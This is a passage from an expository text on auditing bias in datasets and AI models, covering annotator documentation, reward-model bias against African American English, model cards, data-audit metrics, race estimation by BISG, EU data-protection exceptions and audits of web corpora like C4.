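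A later study by some of the same researchers complicates the case for recording annotators' race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and 173 to rate a larger set of 571, and asked both groups about their beliefs. They expected white annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the 641 and 20% of the 173 were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

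Annotators' politics and beliefs mattered more. In the larger set of posts, conservative annotators rated African American English as more offensive and more racist. In the smaller set, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, were slightly more likely to call the dialect racist (a correlation of 0.09). They also saw much less racism in posts that were hostile to Black people (a correlation of −0.57). A dataset could therefore have racially balanced annotators and still have labels that depend heavily on their attitudes.

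### What to record about annotation

Few datasets come with this information. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a form for recording it, with 25 questions covering the work from task design to data release. Like a datasheet, the form is meant to make developers think as well as to inform others, but it focuses on the people who supply the labels.

The form starts with the task. Developers state which parts of the task are subjective, what they assume about the annotators, and the exact instructions the annotators receive. If the tweet collections had included this information, readers could have seen whether the annotators knew anything about dialect.

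Next, developers explain how they chose the annotators. They report whose views they sought or excluded, give any demographic statistics they have, and consider whether the annotators included people whom the system will affect. Crowdworkers are not a cross-section of the public. More than 60% of those in the United States are women, for example, while in most other countries the majority are men. Experience can matter as much as demographics. In one study that Díaz and colleagues cite, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods interpreted tweets by young gang members very differently from trained social-work students. But expertise can also cause errors, as when medical experts were more likely than laypeople to think a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

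Questions about the platform cover pay and whether annotators could ask for clarification. Both affect the labels as well as the workers. Surveys found that 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. That risk gives them a reason to guess which answers the client wants.

Developers must also explain how they combined several annotators' answers into one label. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, a majority vote labels it offensive and discards the other two answers, even if they came from the only annotators who speak the dialect. Díaz and colleagues recommend analysing disagreements between groups and considering whether to publish them. The last questions cover what might make labels outdated, such as new slang, and whether annotators can withdraw their answers.

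Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an invented project to label 20,000 tweets. The project's developers favour annotators who have experienced online harassment and screen out people who fail to recognise plainly toxic tweets. The form records these choices, so readers can see them and decide whether they agree. Because the example is hypothetical, it provides no evidence that filling in the form improves labels.

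### The ratings that tune chatbots

Annotators also influence the later stages of a chatbot's training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so its answers get higher scores. If the reward model has learned a prejudice from the annotators, this step can pass it on to the chatbot.

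Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English. They took 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to convert them all into the dialect. Every model then picked the preferred answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly chose a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but chose an answer that gave a number when the question was in African American English.

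The reward models also gave lower scores to answers in African American English, and scored replies in standard English higher even when the question was in the dialect. Favoring standard English might not always be a fault. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

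The main weakness of the evidence is the conversion software. Student speakers of the dialect rated part of its output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models significantly preferred standard English and nine preferred African American English. These texts came mostly from social media and had no question attached, so they were not a fair test of reward models either. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of African American English in the preference data partly caused the falls in accuracy, but they did not retrain a model to check.

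Such a bias often cannot be traced to the annotators, because developers publish little about them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics. One exception is PRISM, a 2024 dataset that links each person's ratings to their background. Another is Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people from five countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

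Some preference data have no human annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, describes UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which AI systems supply the ratings because this is cheaper. A record of such data can't describe the annotators' age or race, so it would need to identify the model that did the rating and reproduce its instructions. Any prejudice in that model could spread to every chatbot that developers tune with its ratings.

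Testing reward models directly can partly make up for missing records. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions that reward models score highly with those of American social groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people's opinions overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from closest match to most distant. The models matched people with incomes below $30,000 more closely than some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Such tests can show whose opinions the models match most closely, but not whether the cause is the choice of annotators, their instructions or the underlying language model.

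Knowing who the annotators were may not be enough, because some of their answers may not express real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In its analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, and such a filter might remove more people from one group than another, but whether a developer used one clearly belongs in the record.

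### Model cards

Developers usually record design choices in a model card, a format Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for short documents about trained models. The card covers who built the model, its intended uses, its training and test data, its performance, and any ethical concerns or caveats. It should report performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as dark-skinned women, because an average can hide poor performance for one group.

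Performance figures for each group are only as useful as the target they are measured against. A model card for the health algorithm could have truthfully reported that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. To discover the problem, a reader would have needed to know why cost was chosen and how the predictions compared with patients' actual illness.

Many model cards contain little information about performance or limitations. In a 2024 study, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from the Hugging Face platform and found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A later count by Toma and colleagues found that 993 of 1,000 popular models on the platform had a card, but only 231 of the 926 English cards had at least 1,000 words of description.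 The two samples are too different to show a trend, since Toma and colleagues looked only at popular models. Word count also doesn't measure candour, since a short card can disclose problems that a long one omits.

### Equally accurate alternatives

A standard model card describes the model the developers chose and leaves out the ones they rejected, which may have been just as accurate but fairer. Developers train many versions of a model, with different features, settings or random starting points, and several may reach the same accuracy while making mistakes about different people. Black, Raghavan and Barocas discussed this possibility, known as model multiplicity, in a 2022 paper.

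The hypothetical firm with 60 male and 40 female applicants, half of each group qualified, shows how this can happen. Suppose one model accepts all 30 qualified men but only 10 of the 20 qualified women, while another accepts 24 of the qualified men and 16 of the qualified women. Neither accepts anyone unqualified. Both make 10 mistakes and are 90% accurate, but the first has an equal opportunity gap of 50 percentage points and the second has none, because it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. If the developers recorded only the first model and its accuracy, people reading the record would not know that there had been a choice. The developers themselves would need to know which applicants were qualified to recognize the choice, because the fairer model could again look less accurate if both were scored against the managers' hiring decisions.

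Two reward models in Mire and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. They chose the preferred answer in standard English 82% and 83% of the time. On text converted to African American English, the first model's accuracy was seven percentage points lower and the second's was two points lower. Different teams built these models from different data, so the comparison does not prove that either team could have matched the other's result without a trade-off. But a developer choosing between them by their accuracy in standard English would have had almost no reason to prefer the second.

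Black and colleagues see multiplicity as an opportunity, because developers can sometimes reduce unfairness without losing accuracy. They also see a problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting someone on grounds of accuracy if an equally accurate model would have accepted them. Recording the alternatives would let outsiders ask why the developers chose the model they did. The record should include how many versions the developers compared, since with enough versions and a small test group, one will probably appear fair by chance.

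### The cost of a fuller record

Miceli and colleagues want documentation to go further still and describe the whole process by which people produce data. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, published in 2022, they worked with data workers at companies in Bulgaria and Argentina that collect and label data for clients. Their reason is that a dataset reflects working conditions and relations between clients, managers and workers, which a description of the finished product leaves out. Díaz and colleagues likewise report that annotators often assume the client knows best and try to judge as the client would. If so, a record that lists only the annotators' characteristics could lead readers to blame them for prejudices in a client's categories or instructions.

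One objection is that keeping these records takes too much work. Someone has to save each version of the instructions, keep each annotator's answers as well as the final labels, and write down the reasons for decisions while people still remember them. This would be hardest for small developers, and a form filled out in a rush could be as uninformative as many existing cards.

Detailed records can also expose the annotators. In a small group, a combination of age, sex and country may be enough to identify someone, and the questions about racial attitudes in *Annotators with Attitudes* are even more sensitive. Publishing only totals for each group reduces the risk, but then outsiders can't check whether one group's labels differ from another's. Workers may also be unable to correct a misleading record. Díaz and colleagues write that content moderators often have to sign non-disclosure agreements,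 and that Amazon's crowdwork platform reportedly suspended people for criticising the company.

Companies may object that their instructions, targets and rejected models are trade secrets. This objection is more plausible for detailed instructions, which a competitor could copy, than for a target. In the health-care case, the target was common knowledge in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, which required the hospital's records.

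## Measuring bias in records about people

Documents about a dataset can leave out its faults, so an auditor with access to the records should examine them directly. This inspection of the training data, called a data audit, is simplest for a table with one row per person, such as the hypothetical firm's file of 100 applicants. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, proposed measures for three faults in such data: too few people from a group, labels that are wrong more often for that group, and features that reveal who belongs to it. They also introduced these faults into real datasets to see which ones made models unfair.

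### Counting who is in the data

The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share:

RD = Pr(*s* = *a*) − Pr(*s* = *d*)

Here *s* is the protected attribute, *a* the advantaged group and *d* the disadvantaged one. The firm's file has 60 men and 40 women, so RD = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Zero would mean equal numbers, and a negative value would mean more women than men.

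Whether a difference of 0.20 indicates underrepresentation depends on the population the system will serve. The file has the right proportion of women if they make up 40% of future applicants, but their share of the file is ten percentage points too low if they make up half. Ceccon and colleagues therefore leave it to practitioners to set an acceptable range based on that population. The formula compares only two groups, so an auditor studying several ethnic groups has to compare each one with everyone else.

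### Why the records cannot reveal their own wrong labels

Label bias is harder to measure. In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues control it with a flip rate, the share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels that they change to unfavourable ones:

*f* = Pr(*y*′ = unfavourable | *y* = favourable, *s* = *d*)

In this formula, *y* is the right label and *y*′ is the one in the file. The firm's managers rejected 10 of the 20 qualified women, so the flip rate for women is 10/20, or one half, while for men it is zero.

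That calculation uses the number of qualified women, which the file does not contain. The file shows only that the managers hired 10 women and rejected 30. If they hired no unqualified women, very different flip rates could have produced the same file.

| Women who were qualified | Hired | Qualified but rejected | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 3/4 |

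In the top row the managers judged every woman correctly, and in the bottom row they turned away three quarters of a fully qualified group. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as a test of ability, to find out which row is true.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that this difficulty is general. Opposing explanations of how the data arose can fit any dataset equally well. Every method of measuring or reducing bias therefore depends on assumptions about causes, including ethical assumptions about which causes are acceptable. In one of their medical examples, recorded disease differs between races because of unequal access to health care. In another, software extracts diagnoses from written reports less accurately in some languages. Both problems can produce a difference between groups in the same column of a table, but they may need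 different remedies.

### An indirect sign of wrong labels

Although the flip rate can't be measured, wrong labels may leave detectable patterns in the data. If managers reject qualified women haphazardly, some of the rejected women will have records just like those of the women they hired, and a model will have difficulty telling the two apart. The separation difference measures whether a model distinguishes between labels less well for one group than for the other.

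It is based on the AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a model ranks people. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hired applicant higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5.

The auditor trains a model on part of the file and uses the rest to calculate four such probabilities. Two are within groups: a hired man against a rejected man, and a hired woman against a rejected woman. The other two are across groups: a hired man against a rejected woman, and a hired woman against a rejected man. In symbols,

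SD = ½ [(AUC*ₐ* − AUC*_d*) + (xAUC(*a*, *d*) − xAUC(*d*, *a*))]

where xAUC(*a*, *d*) is the probability that a person from group *a* with a favourable label outranks a person from group *d* with an unfavourable one. A positive result means that the labels are harder to predict for the disadvantaged group.

The hypothetical firm shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the files list a diploma that all the qualified applicants have and nobody else has, but the auditor does not know this. A model that uses only the diploma gives everyone who has one a score of 80% and everyone else zero. Among men, it ranks every pair correctly, for an AUC of 1. Among women, each hired applicant outranks 20 of the 30 rejected ones and ties with the other 10, for an AUC of 0.83. The within-group difference is therefore 0.17. Across groups, the AUC is 0.83 for hired men against rejected women and 1 for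 hired women against rejected men, so that difference is −0.17. The two differences cancel, so the separation difference is exactly zero even though half of the qualified women have the wrong label.

If the files also list membership of the club from the earlier example, to which 90% of the women and 10% of the men belong, the separation difference rises to 0.07. If the model can work out everyone's sex, the difference is 0.08. The flip rate is one half in all three cases, so the separation difference depends on how well the model can tell the groups apart as well as on the wrong labels. It can also miss errors that follow a rule. If the managers had rejected every qualified woman who had taken maternity leave, and the files recorded the leave, a model could learn to predict every decision correctly, and the separation difference would again be zero.

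When Ceccon and colleagues added wrong labels, the measure rose in nearly every dataset, though in one the rise was barely noticeable. It stayed fairly stable when they introduced the other faults. They set no threshold between mild and excessive bias for any of their measures, so for now these are more useful for comparing datasets than for judging whether one is acceptable.

### How much the other features reveal

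To measure proxies, the auditor trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features and calculates its AUC. A result near 0.5 means the features contain almost no information about group membership.

Club membership alone gives an AUC of 0.90. For a woman and a man picked at random, there is an 81% chance that only the woman is a member and an 18% chance that both or neither are, which counts as half. Because a model can combine features, this test can also detect traits that no single column reveals. It does not require knowing who was qualified, but a high result is only a warning, since the information may be of no use to a model.

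### Planting faults in real datasets

Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets popular in fairness research. Five are tables, covering income (Adult, from the 1994 US census), reoffending (Compas), crime in American communities (Crime), employment (Folktables, from a US Census Bureau survey) and credit (German). The other two contain chest X-rays (NIH) and pictures of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). The researchers set aside a sample of each dataset for testing and introduced faults only into the data used to build the models. They applied no special fairness correction to the models and repeated each experiment ten times.

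To simulate underrepresentation, the researchers deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records. To simulate label bias, they changed the same shares of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap, where 0.08 means eight percentage points, and the AUC for predicting the protected attribute from the other features. The Adult dataset appears twice because they tested two protected attributes in it.

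| Dataset and attribute | Gap with no planted fault | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | 100% of labels flipped | AUC for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
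| German, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the entire disadvantaged group changed the gap by at most 0.05 in six of the eight rows. The clearest exception is sex in the Adult data, where removing all the women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. When a fifth of the women remained, the gap was 0.09, nearly the same as with all of them. The size of the increase also depends on the model. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, removing all the women raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30.

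The gap for marital status shrank when unmarried people were missing from the training data, probably because only 7% of them had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained without unmarried people cannot learn to associate being unmarried with a lower income.

Flipping labels did much more damage. When all the high-earning women in the Adult training data were labelled as low earners, the model correctly identified only 5% of high-earning women in the test sample, compared with 60% of high-earning men. The gap grew most where the other features best predicted the protected attribute. The four rows with an AUC above 0.9 have the four largest gaps after complete flipping, while Compas and Folktables, which have the weakest proxies, show no significant change.

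Jones and Glocker explain this pattern with an equation:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*ₐ* *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) · *p*(*a* | *x*)

The left side is the probability of label *y* for someone with features *x*. The right side averages each group's probability of that label over the groups *a*, weighted by the probability that a person with those features belongs to each group. If the features make membership obvious, one weight is close to 1 and the model can in effect learn a separate rule for each group, so wrong labels in one group affect only that group's rule. If the features give no information about membership, the weights are the same for everyone, and the correct labels of one group partly make up for the wrong labels of the other.

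Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, in eleven combinations of medical images and patient traits. Where the AUC for predicting the trait was below 0.9, the wrong labels did not significantly reduce accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further the easier the group was to identify. Ceccon and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by removing the features most closely related to the protected attribute one by one. As they did so, flipped labels widened the gap between groups less.

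Blending does harm that the gap does not measure. When the researchers flipped all the favourable labels of Black defendants in Compas, the gap fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly cleared fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. Another model, a support vector classifier, cleared nobody in either group, so its gap was zero. An auditor should therefore report each group's rate as well as the difference between them.

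Adding people from a disadvantaged group could do harm if some of their labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues compared leaving the group out with including it after flipping a fifth of its favourable labels. In six of the eight cases, the gap was smaller when they left the group out. In five of those six, the improvement was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions, which weakens the evidence. In the sixth, marital status in the Adult dataset, removing the group helped even with no labels flipped. Still, the result is a good reason to check the labels before collecting more records of the same kind.

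### How far the results reach

Ceccon and colleagues call their test samples "unbiased", meaning only that they sampled the original datasets at random and added no bias. The samples keep any prejudice already in the original labels, so the experiments can show the effects of adding bias to a dataset but not how unfair its labels were to begin with.

A model can copy such prejudice and still look fair on test data that share it, as with the hypothetical firm's files. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a constructed example. Ceccon and colleagues advise practitioners to look for several possible targets and choose carefully among them. The cost bias in the American health-care algorithm came to light this way.

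The effect of underrepresentation depends on the data and the task. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on images or text, then trained them further on fixed-size sets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. In one collection of chest X-rays, including older patients in the further training made no difference to how well the models performed on them. In a collection of skin images from different sources, accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the further training left it out. The initial training used a random sample of all the data, so even at 0% the group was not entirely new to the models.

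Alloula and colleagues found that the best guide to how a group responded to more data was the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image or text. If the model represents two groups in much the same way, what it learns from one carries over to the other. The further apart the representations are, the more each group needs examples of its own. A group's response was not consistently related to how rare it had been in the earlier training, how badly the model performed on it, or how unevenly its labels were divided. The researchers prove part of their explanation for the case where developers retrain only the model's last layer, and they describe their evidence that separation is the cause as preliminary. An auditor could measure this separation to decide whether to spend money on more records from a group or on better records in general.

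Balance may matter more in face recognition, because the system has to tell individuals apart and the details that distinguish people in one group may be less useful in another. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, commercial face-analysis systems, which estimate traits such as sex, made most of their errors on dark-skinned women, although that result did not isolate the effect of the training data. None of the datasets discussed above involves recognising faces. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024) provides a more suitable experiment. It trained some face-recognition models on real faces alone and others on demographically balanced sets that included synthetic faces, and reported accuracy for each group.

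Ceccon and colleagues caution against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. Reliable records from disadvantaged groups are often scarce, so the researchers recommend prioritizing them for testing over training. A model may perform adequately without many training examples from a group, but nobody can measure its errors on that group unless the test data includes its members.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

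All three measures, like the fairness gaps, require the auditor to know each person's group. Firms often lack this information, sometimes because of the law. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how American credit-card and car-loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not require applicants to state it. They may invite applicants to volunteer their race for compliance checks, provided the answer does not affect the decision.

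American regulators and companies often estimate race instead, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two kinds of census figures, how common a surname is within each racial group and what share of a neighbourhood's residents belong to each group:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(surname | race) × Pr(race | place)

Suppose two in every 1,000 Black Americans have a certain surname, compared with one in every 1,000 white Americans, and a neighbourhood is 30% Black and 70% white. The estimated share of residents who are Black and have that surname is 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006, and the share who are white and have it is 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. The estimated probability that a resident with the surname is Black is 0.0006/0.0013, or 46%.

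The US consumer-finance regulator used the method in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car-loan company. The case was controversial, partly because earlier comparisons had found that the method exaggerated racial gaps.

Chen and colleagues traced this exaggeration to the way analysts used the probabilities. A common approach assigns each person to a group if the probability for that group is above a threshold, and leaves out anyone who doesn't reach the threshold for any group. This can exaggerate the gap between groups because where people live is related to their income as well as their race. In a worked example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood of 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one. It rejects everyone in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. With a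 threshold of 50%, the analyst assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged group, and finds a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities as weights. Each person in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged group and 0.3 of a member of the disadvantaged group. The weighted estimate is exactly right in this example, but it can be wrong when a lender treats neighbours differently by race. The table applies both methods to three lenders serving these two neighbourhoods and gives the gaps in percentage points. The first two lenders' policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is added for illustration. The third lender approves 80% of the advantaged group and 60% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poor one.

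| Lending policy | True gap | Estimate with a threshold | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours the advantaged group among neighbours | 36 | 48 | 19 |

The weighted estimates for the last two lenders are almost the same, although one favours the disadvantaged group and the other discriminates against it. The analyst knows only which neighbourhood each applicant lives in, so the estimates average out any difference in treatment within a neighbourhood. The method is therefore least reliable for detecting the kind of direct discrimination an audit is often meant to find.

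Chen and colleagues found the same two tendencies in real mortgage data. They estimated applicants' race from location alone in about 17 million American applications from 2011 and 2012 that also recorded race. Thresholds exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% tended to increase the exaggeration, and it raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

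The underlying probabilities can be wrong too. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, so the errors are strongly correlated with race. The formula also assumes that surnames and places are unrelated within each racial group, which may well be false, for instance if families from the same country settle near one another. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that this assumption causes systematic errors for minority subpopulations, and reduces them by adding state voter file data on where surnames occur.

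More accurate race probabilities would not be enough to measure disparities reliably. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that the standard estimates assume race has no further connection with the outcome once surname, address and other recorded traits are known. It proposes a method called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname has no further connection with the outcome once race, address and the other traits are known. This assumption is more plausible when decisions are made by a program that never sees names than by a manager who reacts to them. Limiting the privacy risks of such estimates does not necessarily remove their errors. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a system LinkedIn uses to measure bias by race among its American members. The system is designed to protect members'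 privacy, but its designers say the method still needs refining for LinkedIn's membership.

### Permission to use the real data in Europe

In the European Union, the main obstacle is data-protection law, which in principle prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the hypothetical firm could keep its sex column under the ordinary rules, but it would need an exception to record applicants' ethnic origin.

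The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an exception for providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes many hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. As an example of why the extension is needed, the legislators say that biased tools for scoring permit and licence applications could keep some groups from using public services.

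Processing sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply. A firm must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them with up-to-date measures, including replacing names with pseudonyms. It must restrict access to authorised people and document that access. No other party may receive or see the data. The firm must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

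For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a states that this extension does not oblige them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so under the AI Act.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported in principle the wider exception that the European Commission had originally proposed in November 2025. They accepted that using sensitive data to look for bias carries risks, but thought that undetected bias could put more people at risk. The proposal required only that processing be "necessary", and they wanted to restore the stricter test to prevent abuse. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the exception limited to cases in which the possible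 harm was serious enough to justify it. They also asked for concrete examples and objected that the wording didn't make clear whether the newly covered organisations had a duty to look for bias or only permission.

The final text meets most of these objections. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), says the Council and the Parliament both restored strict necessity. The legislators also added the example about permits and the statement that the extension creates no duty. But they did not adopt an explicit test of seriousness. A "negative impact on fundamental rights" could include minor harms, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much bias justifies collecting data on people's ethnic origin or religion.

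The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to verify an audit. Because no other party may see the sensitive data, an independent researcher could not recalculate the firm's gaps from the original records, and it is unclear how far the firm could share those records with an auditor it hired. After deleting the records, the firm could not repeat the calculation itself if someone questioned the result. Even with permission to use sensitive data, the firm would have to ask its applicants about their ethnic origin, and those who suspect that it discriminates have the most reason not to answer.

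## Auditing text and image collections too large to read

The measures for tables of people need a row for each person and a column for the person's group, and a pretraining corpus has neither. Google researchers made one such corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and used it to train the language model T5. C4 contains 365 million documents, which would take one person almost 700 years to read at one minute each without stopping. Most of the pages also contain little information about who wrote them.

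Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published one of the first audits of a large web text corpus, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They argue that documentation of web data should cover where the text came from, what it contains and what the dataset's makers removed. Auditors have several methods for finding this out, and each misses different things.

### Sources, samples and searches

The web addresses are the easiest part to examine. Google's patent site supplied more of C4's text than any other site. To estimate which countries the pages came from, Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen addresses and found 51.3% in the United States. India has tens of millions of English speakers but only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria has 0.03% as many. These figures are rough, because a site run from Lagos may be hosted on a server in Virginia.

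Auditors can learn what the pages contain by examining a random sample, which works well for common features but often misses rare ones. A slur that appears in one document in a million would be in about 365 of C4's documents, but a sample of 100,000 documents would have only a 10% chance of including one.

A search index lets auditors examine a collection too large to read. A program goes through the whole corpus once and lists, for every word, the documents that contain it, much like the index of a book. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, combined an index with a fast counting tool and applied them to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. They found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's Llama model, were duplicates. Duplicates matter for prejudice because a hostile page that appears a thousand times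 counts a thousand times, both in the audit and in training. With an index, however, auditors find only what they think to search for.

### Words that occur together

Auditors also count which words appear near each other. Raw counts can mislead, because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

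PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) · *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of sentences that contain word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. In a hypothetical corpus of one million sentences, "she" occurs in 200,000, "he" in 300,000, and "nurse" and "writer" in 1,000 each. If "nurse" had no connection with "she", about 20% of the sentences with "nurse", or 200, would also contain "she".

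| Pair | Expected by chance | Found | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 200 | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| nurse, he | 300 | 150 | ½ | −1 |
| writer, she | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| writer, he | 300 | 300 | 1 | 0 |

A PMI of zero means two words are unrelated, and each additional point doubles how often they occur together. "Writer" appears with "he" more often than with "she", but only because "he" is the more common word. "Nurse" has a real association with "she".

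PMI is unreliable for rare words. A job title that occurs only once, in a sentence with "she", has a PMI of 2.3, well above that of "nurse". PMI also doesn't account for meaning, so a writer who complains that people assume every nurse is a woman strengthens the association as much as a writer who makes that assumption.

A related method is to count positive and negative words near the names of groups. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". With two other lists of charged words, the gap shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 2.0 and 1.4. It also varied by source, from 4.5 points in New York Times articles to almost zero in Al Jazeera articles. These counts don't show whether a model trained on the text picks up the pattern.

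The direction of a result can depend on the method. Elazar and colleagues scored the sentiment of whole sentences and found that most names of religious, racial and gender groups appeared in neutral or mildly positive sentences, though terms with "black" scored lower in every corpus. The Pile's creators, whose dataset was one of those corpora, had earlier scored the words found most often near such names, and the scores for most names were mildly negative.

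### Errors in the detector

For anything more complicated than a word count, auditors use classifiers, programs that label each document as, say, toxic or harmless. The classifier's mistakes then become mistakes in the audit, and they may affect some groups more than others.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents in African American English and 10,000 in the English typical of white writers, and 100 of each are toxic. An auditor's detector catches all of these, but it also wrongly flags harmless documents at the same rates as Sap and colleagues' tweet classifier, 46.3% for African American English and 9.0% for the English typical of white writers. It would flag about 4,684 of the documents in African American English and 991 of the others. The auditor would report toxicity rates of 47% and 10%, when the true rate for both is 1%.

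Auditors also need a classifier to find African American English, and it can be just as unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for the dialect. They used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues, which was trained on tweets. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then checked a sample of the texts it had flagged in C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with the lowest confidence scores, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne.

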